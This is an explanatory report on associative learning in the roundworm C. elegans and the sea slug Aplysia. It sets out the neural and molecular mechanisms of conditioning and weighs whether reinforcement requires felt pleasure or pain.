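# Associative learning in nematodes and sea slugs, and whether reinforcement requires felt valence

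## What is being asked about the worm and the sea slug?

Associative learning links one event to another, or an action to what follows it. Biologists have traced it to single nerve cells and molecules in two small invertebrates, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, and the sea slug *Aplysia californica*. The worm learns which smells and tastes go with food and which go with hunger. The slug learns from food and from electric shock. Meals and shocks usually feel good or bad to people, but nobody has settled whether the worm or the slug, with their very small nervous systems, feels anything. Because both animals still learn, they give some reason to question the natural assumption that the feeling causes the learning.

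The running example is an experiment on *C. elegans*, a nematode that is strongly attracted to the smell of butanone, which some of the bacteria it eats give off. In *Parallel encoding of sensory history and behavioral preference*, Cho, Brueggemann and colleagues (2016) washed adult worms off their food, kept them for 90 minutes in liquid with butanone but no food, washed them again, and tested whether they would still crawl toward the smell. The worms were no longer attracted to it. Worms that were given butanone with food became more attracted to it than before, so exposure to the smell alone cannot explain the loss of attraction.

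Cho and colleagues call this aversive learning, though with butanone the worms lose their attraction to it rather than clearly avoiding it. *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* (Chandra, Farah and colleagues, 2023) describes its worms as learning "to ignore" butanone, which seems the better phrase. Salt is a clearer case of avoidance. *The intestinal TORC2 signaling pathway contributes to associative learning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Sakai, Ohno and colleagues, 2017) reports that worms move toward salt concentrations at which they have fed and away from those at which they have starved.

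The butanone result is also less dependable than it sounds. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) ran 14 trials over about two and a half years, exposing unfed worms to butanone for an hour in each. In the first seven, the worms afterwards moved away from the smell. In the next seven, the outcome ranged from reduced to increased attraction, and changing the agar, worms, bacteria, butanone lot and experimenter did not restore the avoidance. Tasnim and colleagues suspect that earlier successes depended on unrecorded laboratory conditions. This is a good reason to be cautious about this protocol, but a weaker reason to doubt that worms learn at all, given the results with salt and other cues.

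If a worm stops seeking butanone, did anything have to feel bad for that to happen? One possibility is that hunger was unpleasant and the worm came to associate the smell with it. Another is that a chemical signal of food shortage reached a nerve cell at about the same time as the signal from the odour, and the cell's influence on movement changed without any feeling being involved. The worm would crawl the same way in either case.

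### Kinds of learning

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. If an experimenter repeatedly touches an *Aplysia*'s siphon, the fleshy spout near its gill, the slug withdraws its gill less and less. Pribadi and Chalasani (2022) note in *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* that a single shock to the head brings the response back, so the slug's muscles have not simply tired.

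Sensitization, by contrast, is a general strengthening of responses after a strong or harmful stimulus, and it does not require paired stimuli. One noxious stimulus makes the slug withdraw more vigorously for several minutes.

Unlike either of these, classical conditioning links two stimuli. The animal learns that one, the conditioned stimulus (CS), predicts another that already matters to it, the unconditioned stimulus (US). In *Aplysia*, the CS can be a light touch to the siphon and the US a strong shock to the tail. After enough pairings, the touch alone triggers a withdrawal about three times as long. In the butanone experiment, the smell is the CS and removal from food is the US.

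Operant conditioning is learning in which an action becomes more or less frequent because of its consequence. A rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever presses it more often. *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3*, Jason Schukraft's survey for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes operant from classical conditioning by whether the behaviour is voluntary. That criterion is hard to apply to a worm or a slug, and defining operant conditioning by consequences avoids the difficulty.

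Sensitization and classical conditioning are easy to confuse in the slug because both strengthen the same reflex. Schukraft illustrates sensitization with a touch paired with a tail shock, which is closer to conditioning under the definitions used here. A comparison group that receives the touch and the shock at unrelated times can distinguish the two. If these slugs respond to a later touch as strongly as slugs that received the touch and shock together, the second group learned nothing from the pairing.

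A separate distinction is between appetitive learning, which is driven by something the animal approaches, such as food, and aversive learning, which is driven by something it avoids, such as shock or starvation. Pribadi and Chalasani object to calling the worm's hunger experiments aversive without qualification, because lacking something good is not the same as encountering something bad. They cite a less disputable case, in which worms avoided the attractive odorant 1-propanol after being soaked in it together with acid.

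Reinforcement is any process in which the consequence of a stimulus or action changes how strongly an animal or a program later responds to the stimulus or repeats the action. This definition does not mention feeling. Many psychologists use the word only for operant conditioning, but the broader sense is common in work on worms and suits a question that covers both smells and actions.

### Functional valence and felt valence

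"Valence" is the word that causes the most trouble. In *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, the philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir (2026) uses it for the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a conscious experience, which this report calls felt valence. Toothache and nausea have negative valence, quenching a thirst has positive valence, and the sight of a brick wall may have none. Weir follows Thomas Nagel in calling an experience conscious if there is something it is like to have it. Sentience is then the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad.

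Worm biologists generally use "valence" to describe something other than a feeling. Frausto, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *cGMP signaling regulates context-dependent sensory valence in C. elegans*, define sensory valence as whether a chemical cue is attractive or repulsive. Carbon dioxide repels well-fed worms and attracts starved ones, so its sensory valence flips with hunger, and an experimenter can establish this by watching which way the worms crawl. From here on, the slightly broader term "functional valence" means the role of a signal or state in promoting approach or avoidance and in driving learning, whether or not the animal feels anything.

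A biologist who writes about "valence coding" in worms is therefore making no claim about feeling. *A high-throughput behavioral screening platform for measuring chemotaxis by C. elegans* uses the phrase "encode the valence" in discussing how signals from several sensory neurons add up to attraction or repulsion. Two of the chemicals in that screen, isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl, both attract worms but appear to do so through different molecular pathways. They have the same functional valence, but the screen could not have shown whether they both feel pleasant to the worm.

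The rest of the vocabulary is ambiguous in the same way, and writers switch between the functional and felt senses without saying so. The plain-language digest of the paper by Cho and colleagues calls food and lack of food "rewards or punishments", which is harmless if read functionally. In *Hungry for Knowledge*, an experiment on hunger and smell learning, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain aversive memory as memory that involves negative, unpleasant or harmful outcomes. "Unpleasant" belongs to the felt sense, but they measured the cosine of the angle between a worm's heading and the direction of the smell. Pribadi and Chalasani define fear functionally as a state that threat-predicting stimuli cause and that leads to protective behaviour, and they set aside how fear is represented inside the animal. A page later they write of mild shock that "causes pain to the animal", which is either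 the felt sense again or a loose way of saying that the shock is noxious.

Neuroscientists who study mammals use "valence" in much the same two senses. Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, ask how the brain decides what is "good" or "bad", and suggest that valence processing may be the function that evolution has conserved best. This is plausible if valence processing means sorting stimuli into those to approach and those to avoid, since nearly every animal that moves has to do that, but it is a bold claim that would need a separate defence if it means pleasure and suffering.

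In 1881, Charles Darwin wrote that earthworms are so eager for certain foods that they "must enjoy the pleasure of eating". He observed their eagerness, which is functional valence, and inferred pleasure, which is felt valence. That inference depends on the assumption that such eagerness implies pleasure.

### The two animals

*C. elegans* lives in rotting fruit and stems, where it feeds on microbes. The adult hermaphrodite, which most laboratories study, has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. In 1986 Sydney Brenner's team at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge published the worm's connectome, a map of all its neurons and the connections between them. As Weir recounts, the team fixed worms chemically, cut them into several thousand ultrathin slices, photographed these under an electron microscope and traced the neurons by hand from image to image, filling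 gaps with material from other worms.

The worm became a model for learning partly because of this map and partly because its genes are easy to manipulate. Researchers can order mutants that lack a chosen gene, or insert a gene that lets them silence a few selected neurons during training and let them fire again during the test. The body is transparent, so they can also track calcium levels in a living neuron with a fluorescent sensor. The neurons are tiny, which makes direct electrical recording difficult. A wiring diagram also falls well short of a working model. OpenWorm, a project to emulate the worm's nervous system in a computer, is unfinished after about 15 years.

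*Aplysia* has around 20,000 neurons, far more than the worm but only about a seventh as many as a fruit fly. Many are so large that an experimenter can easily insert an electrode, and researchers can find the same neuron in one slug after another. That let them follow a simple reflex, the withdrawal of the gill and siphon, from the sensory neuron to the muscle and record what happened at the connections as the slug learned. However, Pribadi and Chalasani point out that much of this work uses dissected nervous systems, and the results do not transfer easily to a whole, behaving animal.

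### The argument under test

These two animals suggest a short argument:

1. *C. elegans* and *Aplysia* learn by reinforcement.
2. *C. elegans* and *Aplysia* feel nothing as good or bad.
3. So reinforcement does not require felt valence.

The argument is valid, because if even one animal learns by reinforcement and feels nothing, then reinforcement can occur without feeling. But both premises have to be true of the same animal. Solid evidence that the slug learns, combined with a strong case that the worm is insentient, would not support the conclusion.

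Premise 1 would fail if the apparent learning were non-associative, which is a real concern with smells. Cho and colleagues found that exposure to butanone makes the worm's odour-sensing neuron less sensitive whether or not food is present, which is sensory adaptation. *Short-term sensory memory mediates adaptation, habituation, and a paradoxical neural-behavioral transformation* describes conditions under which repeating an attractive stimulus can by itself produce an aversive response. Neither effect alone explains why the same smell, presented for the same time, leads to opposite preferences depending on whether the worm could eat. Tasnim and colleagues' failed replications damage the premise only if the failures extend to salt, acid and the other cues, and they do not affect the evidence from *Aplysia*. Someone could also reject premise 1 by insisting that nothing counts as reward or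 reinforcement unless it feels like something. That makes the link between reinforcement and feeling true by definition, and the process that changes the worm's behaviour would still need a name.

Premise 2 is the weak one. Evidence that either animal is sentient would defeat it for that animal, and even a good case for staying undecided would leave the conclusion unsupported. Weir reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine thinks the worm's nervous system is too simple for consciousness, while other researchers are willing to consider that worms might be sentient. The premise would be true if the animals had no experience at all, or if they had experience without valence, something like the meaningless "white-noise sensation" that Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have imagined for certain ancient animals.

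Premise 2 does not follow from the fact that the worm's learning is just molecules acting on molecules, since human learning presumably is too. A complete mechanism would show that feeling need not be listed as a separate part, but not that the mechanism is unfelt as it runs. The opposite argument, that worms must feel hunger as bad because hunger changes their behaviour, also fails because it assumes that reinforcement requires feeling, which is the point in dispute.

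The argument depends heavily on premise 2. If a reader gives premise 1 a probability of 95 percent and premise 2 a probability of 80 percent, and treats them as independent, both hold with a probability of 76 percent, and the conclusion is at least that probable. If the reader gives premise 2 only 50 percent, that minimum falls to 47.5 percent, and better molecular biology would do little to raise it. Other evidence, such as learning without awareness in people, might still support the conclusion.

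### Identity, requirement and evidence

People who connect reinforcement with feeling may be claiming any of three things. The strongest claim is that reinforcement *is* felt valence, so that to learn from a consequence is already to feel it as good or bad. The next strongest is that reinforcement *requires* felt valence. Unlike the first, this claim allows for pleasures and pains that produce no learning, but it still implies that every case of reinforcement involves a feeling. A single system that learned by reinforcement without feeling anything would refute both claims. Both are also open to the liberalism objection, which is that a definition of a mental state is too broad if it covers systems that plainly lack the state. Here, such a system could be a few lines of code that adjust a number after each reward.

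The third claim is only that reinforcement is *evidence* of felt valence. An unfeeling worm that learns by reinforcement would not refute this, just as one false alarm does not show that smoke is no evidence of fire. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often reinforcement occurs in sentient creatures than in insentient ones. Finding reinforcement (R) in an animal multiplies the odds that it is sentient (S) by P(R | S) / P(R | not S). If insentient systems learn from consequences nearly as often as sentient ones do, this factor is close to 1. A factor of 1.2 would raise a prior probability of 10 percent to about 12 percent, and a factor of 10 would raise it to about 53 percent.

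Schukraft thinks the factor is small for simple learning. Habituation occurs in some plants, sensitization in a single-celled organism, and classical conditioning in a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have cut it off from the brain. Weir adds that behaviour can be good evidence of how an animal feels without being good evidence that it feels anything. Rats in pain squint and flatten their cheeks, and since 2011 researchers have scored these grimaces to judge how much pain a rat is in. The score is useful because there is already good reason to think that rats can feel pain. The grimace is a reflex, and an animal with the reflex but no feelings would make the same face. A worm's retreat from a smell previously paired with hunger may likewise be evidence of how the worm feels, if it feels anything, but almost no evidence of whether it does.

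## How does a worm with 302 neurons learn what predicts food or hunger?

Most of the evidence on learning in *C. elegans* comes from counting where worms end up on a plate. Cho and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a square agar plate, with two tiny drops of diluted butanone on one side and two drops of plain ethanol on the other. Sodium azide at the same spots paralysed worms as they arrived, so they could not leave. After one to two hours, the experimenters chilled the plate and counted the worms.

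The count yields a chemotaxis index (chemotaxis is movement toward or away from a chemical):

CI = (worms at the odour − worms at the control) / all worms counted

The index runs from +1, when every worm is at the odour, to −1, when every worm is at the control. Suppose that of 100 untrained worms, 70 go to the butanone, 10 to the ethanol and 20 end up elsewhere. The index is (70 − 10)/100 = 0.6. If 25 go to the butanone and 45 to the ethanol after training, the index is (25 − 45)/100 = −0.2. Training has lowered the index by 0.8, and many laboratories report that change on its own as a "learning index". An index of zero would mean that the worms were indifferent to the smell, and only a negative index means that they avoid it.

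Laboratories divide by different totals. Cho and colleagues leave out worms that never left the starting point, whereas Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025), in *Nematode mind*, divide by every worm on the plate. If 50 sluggish worms had stayed at the start in the example above, the untrained index would still be 0.6 by the first method but 0.4 by the second. A mutation that only slows worms down can therefore look like a loss of interest in the smell, so careful researchers also test untrained worms from each mutant strain.

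### How hunger cancels the attraction of a smell

Worms smell butanone with only one of their two AWC sensory neurons, called AWC-ON. Butanone quiets this neuron, and it becomes active when the smell fades. That activity makes the worm more likely to stop and reverse. Backing up when the smell weakens tends to bring the worm to the source.

Cho and colleagues' experiments, together with earlier work, suggest that training without food sets off this sequence:

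1. Butanone acts on AWC-ON throughout the training and changes the neuron's internal chemistry.
2. AIA, an interneuron (a neuron that connects other neurons) with inputs from many chemical-sensing cells, releases INS-1, a small protein related to insulin.
3. INS-1 acts on AWC through the worm's insulin receptor, DAF-2, which regulates an enzyme called AGE-1.
4. When the odour signal and the insulin signal coincide, EGL-4, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, builds up in the nucleus of AWC.
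5. In the nucleus, EGL-4 modifies a protein that helps to keep genes silent, and so changes which genes the neuron uses.
6. AWC's influence on movement weakens. The neuron still becomes active when the smell fades, but the worm no longer reverses.

Genetic evidence supports the insulin steps. Worms without the *ins-1* gene did not learn to ignore butanone, and putting the gene back in AIA restored the learning. Worms with a weakened *age-1* gene also failed to learn, and the gene had to be restored in AWC-ON to fix this. These results fit the idea that AIA sends the signal and AWC receives it. Cho and colleagues then watched the fourth step by putting a fluorescent tag on EGL-4. The enzyme moved into the nucleus during training in normal worms, but not in worms with weak AGE-1 or a silenced AIA circuit, even though those worms had smelled just as much butanone.

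The evidence that AIA itself is needed is mixed. Cho and colleagues put a fruit-fly ion channel that silences neurons when histamine is present into a group of worm neurons that included AIA. With histamine in the training liquid, the worms learned almost nothing. Removing the channel from AIA restored learning, so AIA contributes. But silencing AIA alone did not impair learning, which suggests that at least one other neuron can compensate for it. Silencing AIA long-term with an overactive potassium channel, which rarely appeared in other neurons, did block learning. The same worms learned normally when butanone was paired with food. So a small circuit around AIA is necessary for learning from hunger but not for learning from food.

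To test the last step, Cho and colleagues put a light-sensitive channel in AWC-ON and switched the neuron on with blue light instead of an odor. Untrained worms reversed, worms trained without food did not, and worms trained with food reversed more than untrained ones. Activating AIB, an interneuron that receives AWC's output, with light triggered reversals equally well before and after training without food. The memory therefore seems to lie at or near AWC's output connections, before the signal reaches AIB. Both kinds of training also raised AWC's detection threshold roughly tenfold, even in the mutants that learned nothing. This threshold reflects how much butanone the worm has met, and the presence or absence of food during training is reflected in AWC's output instead.

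What happens inside the nucleus is less certain. Zwoinska and colleagues cite earlier work in which the protein NRDE-3 carried small RNA molecules that turned down *odr-1*, a gene that AWC needs for smelling. Their own mutants without NRDE-3 showed only a trend toward poorer learning from hunger and no loss of learning from food. The other AWC neuron may matter too, even though it does not detect butanone. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Sasakura, Tsukada and colleagues, 2013) reports that mutants with two AWC-ON cells and no AWC-OFF cell have trouble losing their attraction to butanone, while mutants with two AWC-OFF cells have trouble gaining it.

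### Learning a salt level

Worms taste salt mainly with a pair of neurons called ASE, and the right-hand one, ASER, becomes active when the salt concentration drops. Its connections probably steer the worm back toward higher concentrations. Experience can change the worm's direction, since worms move toward salt levels at which they have fed and away from those at which they have starved.

Learning about salt uses some of the same machinery as learning about smell. INS-1, AGE-1 and a form of the insulin receptor found in the neuron's output fibre all help to change ASER's connections, and the learning again takes about 90 minutes. But Cho and colleagues point out that worms learn a particular concentration of salt, whereas what they learn about butanone holds over a hundredfold range of concentrations. As a worm learns about salt, the concentration that activates ASER moves up or down to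 match, so part of the memory is in what the sensory neuron detects. With butanone, the change in detection is the same whatever the worm has learned.

In *Identifying regulators of associative learning using a protein-labelling approach in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Rahmani, McMillen and colleagues (2026) looked for other molecules involved in salt learning. They gave every neuron an enzyme that attaches a chemical label, biotin, to nearby proteins, and supplied the biotin only during training. The trained worms fed for six hours without salt, while the controls fed for the same time with plenty of it. Untrained worms and controls strongly preferred high salt, with indices of about 0.7 to 0.9, while the trained worms' index fell to about zero. They then collected the labelled proteins and identified them by mass spectrometry.

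They found 706 proteins only in trained worms, which they call the "learning proteome". The name overstates the result, because another 388 proteins appeared only in the controls, and less than a quarter of the trained-only proteins turned up in more than one of the five runs. The two groups also spent six hours at different salt concentrations, which could change a neuron's proteins without any learning. The list did include parts of the insulin pathway already known from salt learning, among them DAF-2 and AGE-1, which is some reassurance that the method works.

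In more informative follow-up tests, Rahmani and colleagues trained mutant worms to test 26 candidates. Losing LGC-46, a receptor in the family that responds to the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, weakened learning. Losing either of two related receptors, ACC-1 and ACC-3, strengthened it, as did losing F46H5.3, an enzyme that probably helps manage the cell's energy supply. Learning also improved with a mutation that overactivates protein kinase A, an enzyme long studied in memory research on other animals. Another mutant seemed to learn better too, but the improvement disappeared when the team bred the mutants with normal worms to remove stray mutations, so it must have come from a different gene.

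### Learning from food, and how long it lasts

Worms that smell butanone while feeding become more attracted to it, but the same training does not alter their response to benzaldehyde, which AWC also detects. Sasakura and colleagues add that the learning does not need serotonin, which is surprising because serotonin signals food in several other worm behaviours. The learning does seem to need glutamate, the transmitter that AWC releases alongside its peptides. *COMPASS-mediated epigenetic regulation of transcription accelerates forgetting with age* reports that worms unable to package glutamate for release fail to learn the link between butanone and food. Those mutants lack the packaging protein in every cell that normally uses it, so the result does not prove that the necessary glutamate comes from AWC.

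Food is hard to study as a reinforcer because it has a smell, a taste and a texture, and because going without it changes nearly everything a worm does. Nishijima and Maruyama (2017), in *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, replaced it with potassium chloride, a salt that attracts worms. The cue was 1-nonanol, a chemical whose smell worms mildly avoid. In each round of training, the worms were exposed to the smell for about ten seconds and then dipped in the salt solution for less than a second. After eight rounds without rests, the worms no longer avoided the smell, and after eight rounds with ten-minute rests, they moved toward it. When two minutes separated the smell from the salt, the worms behaved as if untrained. This is about the cleanest evidence that worms associate one stimulus with another, because these worms were exposed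 to the same smell and salt the same number of times as the trained worms.

The memory also lasted longer when training was spaced out with rests; without them, it faded within six hours. Drugs that block the making of new RNA or protein weakened only the memory from spaced training. Mutations in *crh-1*, the worm's version of a gene called CREB that helps to stabilise memories in many animals, impaired the long-term memory but not the short-term one. Losing NMR-1, part of a glutamate receptor, impaired both. Sasakura and colleagues describe the same genetic pattern in worms that learned to associate 1-propanol with acid. That memory lasted 24 hours after spaced training and three hours after training without rests.

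So a worm's long-term memory depends on different molecules than its short-term memory does, and it may also lie in different neurons.

### Four memories of one smell

Pritz, Itskovits and colleagues (2023), in *Principles for coding associative memories in a compact neural network*, trained worms to form good or bad associations with the smell of butanone, each in a short-term and a long-term version, to find where each kind of memory is stored. For the long-term good memory, worms went through seven rounds of half an hour without food or butanone, then half an hour with both. For the long-term bad memory, they spent two five-hour sessions with butanone but no food. The team then gave the worms a choice between butanone and diacetyl, another attractive smell, with 100 to 150 worms on each plate.

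All four training regimes changed the worms' preference in the expected direction. However, training with food raised attraction mainly at high concentrations of butanone, and training without food lowered it only at low ones, so the researchers had to test the two at different concentrations. A single index therefore cannot be used to compare the strength of the good and bad memories.

Pritz and colleagues recorded calcium activity in individual neurons to locate the memories. They found short-term memories in the sensory neurons, some of which carried information about the cue, some about whether the experience had been good or bad, and some about both. The combined activity of these neurons was enough to work out which training a worm had received. The interneurons that receive signals from the sensory neurons also held short-term memories, and they held most of the long-term memories,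 which were barely detectable in the sensory neurons. A simple weighted sum of sensory inputs accounted for much of the change in the interneurons' signals.

The valence here is functional, in that the activity of certain neurons depends on whether butanone came with food or with hunger. The study also found that no single neuron holds the whole memory. The results fit Cho and colleagues' finding that AWC stores a record of the smell in its sensitivity and a record of the circumstances in its output.

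### Harmful bacteria and serotonin

Some of the bacteria that worms eat can infect and kill them. In *Pathogenic bacteria induce aversive olfactory learning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2005), Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann let worms feed on harmful strains and then offered them a choice of smells. The worms avoided the smell of the strain that had infected them and became more attracted to the smell of familiar, harmless bacteria. Hunger cannot explain this, since the worms had been eating. The closest human parallel is going off a food after food poisoning.

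Infection raised serotonin in a pair of sensory neurons called ADF. The serotonin acted on interneurons through MOD-1, a channel that lets in chloride when serotonin binds to it, which tends to quiet the cell. Zhang and her colleagues suggested that the rise in serotonin may itself be the negative reinforcer. If so, serotonin both promotes egg-laying when a worm has food and causes the worm to learn to avoid food that has made it ill. Its effect depends on which neuron releases it and which receptors it reaches.

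### What dopamine does

Dopamine is the chemical most often linked to reward in mammals, so it is the obvious candidate for a general reinforcement signal in the worm. An adult hermaphrodite has eight dopamine neurons. Four of them, in the head, respond to the touch of bacteria and release dopamine, which slows a well-fed worm so that it stays on the food.

*The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Muralidhara and Hardege, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a rat in a maze. Worms in a T-shaped track had five trials with food in one arm, then five with no food in either. Once the food was gone, normal worms still tended to choose the arm where it had been. Mutants in *cat-2*, the gene for an enzyme that makes dopamine, behaved normally while there was food to find but were much less likely to choose the correct arm afterwards. This looks like a failure to learn or remember,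 but it could also be a failure to search, because *cat-2* mutants do less of the tight, turning search that worms normally begin when food disappears. Worms without the dopamine receptor DOP-3 had trouble in both phases, which makes their poor memory harder to interpret.

Dopamine also matters for learning when there is no food. Normal worms lose much of their attraction to isoamyl alcohol after smelling it while hungry, and *cat-2* mutants lose less of it. The same mutants have trouble learning to avoid low salt after starving in it. Supplying dopamine externally restored both kinds of learning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine signals when something good or bad has happened, because dopamine in the surroundings does not rise and fall with those events. A simpler interpretation is that these circuits need some dopamine in order to learn. However, Muralidhara and Hardege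 describe a proposal that a channel called ASIC-1 boosts dopamine release during learning, in which case the timing of release would matter.

Dopamine's other effects suggest that it has a general supporting role. It affects how quickly worms habituate to taps on the dish, and worms need it to escape the repellent 2-nonanone more strongly after an hour's exposure. Neither effect requires pairing stimuli. The findings on memory conflict. One group found that *cat-2* mutants retain a smell memory longer, while another found that they learn poorly and forget faster. Muralidhara and Hardege suspect that the results differ because some worms were trained on plates and others in liquid, which is plausible because dopamine also controls how worms swim.

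### Forgetting one smell and keeping another

A worm that has learned to ignore diacetyl after smelling it without food recovers its interest after about four hours back on food. This recovery depends on a gene called *tir-1*, so it involves more than the memory wearing out. Sasakura and colleagues describe *tir-1* mutants that smell and learn normally but take about 25 hours to recover. The memory of diacetyl is in AWA, the neuron that detects it, but *tir-1* acts in a different neuron, AWC. The two have no known direct connection, so AWC must influence AWA by releasing something. In *Behavioral Forgetting of Olfactory Learning Is Mediated by Interneuron-Regulated Network Plasticity* (2022), Teo, Kurokawa and colleagues then looked for interneurons that take part in this forgetting.

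In 2026 Takeshi Ishihara's group at Kyushu University reported in *Current Biology* that the missing messenger is a peptide called NLP-47. According to ScholarPeer's *A Worm Peptide Picks Which Smell Memory to Erase* (2026), the team found nine peptide genes active in a smell neuron next to the one that holds the memory, and deleted each in turn. Eight deletions made no difference, but worms without the ninth gene, which encodes NLP-47, still ignored diacetyl after four hours on food. Deleting the peptide's receptor had the same effect, and deleting both was no worse than deleting one, which suggests that they belong to the same pathway. Onishi, Teo and colleagues from the same group had already named the peptide and its receptor in a 2022 conference talk, *Neuropeptide NLP-47 and its receptor GNRR-1 accelerate forgetting of olfactory memory*.

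The signal passes from the smell neuron through a relay neuron to the neuron that holds the memory. Silencing the signalling neurons with light while the worms rested on food blocked forgetting, but silencing them during training did not. So the pathway removes a memory but is not needed to form one.

The team also taught worms to ignore two smells at once. Worms without the pathway forgot isoamyl alcohol at the normal rate but went on ignoring diacetyl. This shows that the two memories fade by separate routes, only one of which needs NLP-47, but not that a normal worm chooses which memory to discard. *COMPASS-mediated epigenetic regulation of transcription accelerates forgetting with age* reports that butanone memory is also actively erased, and that this depends on peptides released from AWC. Landschaft-Berliner, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) found that cold and lithium can slow forgetting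 (*Cold and lithium delay forgetting of olfactory memories in Caenorhabditis elegans*).

### One reinforcement signal or several?

The word "reinforcer" can mean either the event that changes an animal's behaviour, such as a meal, or the signal inside the animal that causes the change. For the worm, the events are easy to list, but the signals are only partly known.

| What the worm learns | Reinforcing event | Signal inside the worm |
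|---|---|---|
| To ignore butanone | Lack of food | INS-1, from AIA and perhaps other neurons, acting on AWC |
| To seek butanone more strongly | Food | Unclear; works without serotonin or the AIA circuit |
| To seek or leave a salt level | Food or lack of food | INS-1 acting on ASER; some versions also need dopamine |
| To approach 1-nonanol | Taste of potassium chloride | Starts mainly in ASER; the rest of the route is unclear |
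| To avoid 1-propanol | Acid | Unclear; needs the glutamate receptor NMR-1 |
| To avoid harmful bacteria | Infection | Probably serotonin from ADF, acting through MOD-1 |
| To return to one arm of a maze | Food | Unclear; needs dopamine |

The insulin pathway is the best candidate for a common signal because it connects hunger to both smell and salt. But worms still learn to associate butanone with food when the AIA circuit is silent, so this pathway signals hunger but not food. Cho and colleagues suggest that another interneuron, AIM, may provide the food signal for long-term memories.

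There also doesn't seem to be one general hunger signal. Muralidhara and Hardege report that a neuron called RIC releases octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline, when food is absent, and that octopamine produces some of the behaviour of a starving worm. But when Cho and colleagues silenced RIC during training, the worms learned to ignore butanone as usual. Silencing NSM, a major source of serotonin, made no difference either.

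These negative results don't rule out a shared signal, because a signal with several sources could persist after the loss of any one of them. Silencing AIA alone also had no effect, and only further experiments showed that it was involved. Even so, the evidence fits several local signals better than a single common one. The local signals share some parts, and dopamine affects many of them, but each acts on the pathway for a particular cue.

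In the worm, hunger acts on the AWC neurons through an insulin-like protein, and infection acts on other neurons through serotonin. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement is felt valence. If each of these signals is a feeling of badness, the worm has several such feelings in different places, and nothing yet found in its learning circuits brings them together. If the feeling is instead a state of the whole worm that underlies them all, it is distinct from the reinforcement signals, and evidence for it must come from elsewhere.

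## How does a sea slug learn to expect a shock?

A shock to an *Aplysia*'s tail has a broader effect than hunger or infection has in the worm, because it releases serotonin onto many touch-sensitive neurons at once. The slug learns to associate one particular touch with the shock because the neurons that responded to that touch were active just before the serotonin arrived.

Most of this work concerns the reflex that protects the gill, which lies in a cavity under a flap called the mantle shelf. The flap ends in the siphon. When something touches the shelf or the siphon, both contract along with the gill and withdraw into the cavity. In the shortest path for this reflex, a sensory neuron with endings in the siphon forms a synapse, or connection, directly with a motor neuron that makes the muscles contract. Other paths run through interneurons. Some *Aplysia* neurons are up to a millimetre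 across, and a sensory neuron and a motor neuron removed from the animal will form their synapse again in a dish, as Zhao, Wang and Martin (2009) describe in *Preparation of Aplysia Sensory-motor Neuronal Cell Cultures*.

Habituation weakens this synapse. Krasne and Glanzman (1995), in *What We Can Learn from Invertebrate Learning*, describe training with five to ten gentle touches, three minutes apart. With each touch, the sensory neuron releases less transmitter, so the motor neuron responds less. Early studies found no significant contribution from reduced sensitivity in the skin. The effect fades within an hour, although well-spaced training can make it last for weeks. But when the tail is touched repeatedly, the siphon's response seems to weaken through changes in interneurons instead, according to *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia*.

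### From a shock to a stronger reflex

A tail shock has the opposite effect. Hawkins (1984), in *A Cellular Mechanism of Classical Conditioning*, sets out the sequence behind short-term sensitization:

1. The shock excites facilitatory neurons, which release serotonin and other transmitters onto or near the endings of the sensory neurons.
2. Serotonin binds to a receptor that switches on adenylyl cyclase, an enzyme that makes the messenger molecule cAMP.
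3. cAMP activates protein kinase A, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins.
4. One of those proteins is part of a type of potassium channel, or is associated with it, and the phosphate keeps the channel closed for a long time.
5. Potassium flowing out of the neuron helps to end each spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its fibre. With these channels closed, later spikes last longer.
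6. More calcium enters the ending during a longer spike, and the calcium causes it to release more transmitter.
7. The motor neuron fires more, and the gill and siphon withdraw further.

A scratch sensitizes the slug for minutes and an electric shock for hours, while repeated shocks can sensitize it for weeks. Long-lasting sensitization requires new proteins. Protein kinase A and other enzymes activate CREB, the protein whose worm version also supports long-term memory, and CREB turns on other genes. The sensory neurons then grow more and larger sites for releasing transmitter. *Cell and molecular analysis of long-term sensitization in Aplysia* reports that the direct connections between sensory and motor neurons were 2.2 times as strong in sensitized slugs as in controls.

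It is less clear how much of the memory lies in those connections. Walters (2018), in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, discusses an experiment in which researchers injected unshocked slugs with RNA from the nerve centres of shocked ones. The recipients became sensitized, while RNA from unshocked donors had no such effect. The experimenters took the RNA to be part of the memory itself. Walters replies that the RNA could have come from any of the many other cells that a shock excites. He also reports that staged lobster attacks sensitized slugs and made their sensory neurons more excitable, but that researchers did not observe stronger synapses afterwards. Slugs can apparently become sensitized, then, without the synaptic change that laboratory shocks produce.

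### One touch with a shock, another without

Carew, Walters and Kandel first conditioned the withdrawal reflex in 1981 by pairing siphon touch with tail shock. The slugs learned in fewer than 30 trials and remembered for at least several days. Slugs that received the touch and the shock at separate or random times, or only one of the two, showed a much smaller increase in their response. Pribadi and Chalasani add that about ten touches without a shock extinguished the learned response.

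In 1983 Carew, Hawkins and Kandel ran a version in which each slug served as its own control. They used two weak stimuli, one to the siphon and one to the mantle shelf, and adjusted them until both produced about the same withdrawal. For half of the slugs, the siphon stimulus came half a second before each tail shock, and the mantle stimulus came at a different time. For the other half, the two stimuli were swapped. Both groups therefore received the same stimuli and shocks, and only the pairing with shock differed between the two sites.

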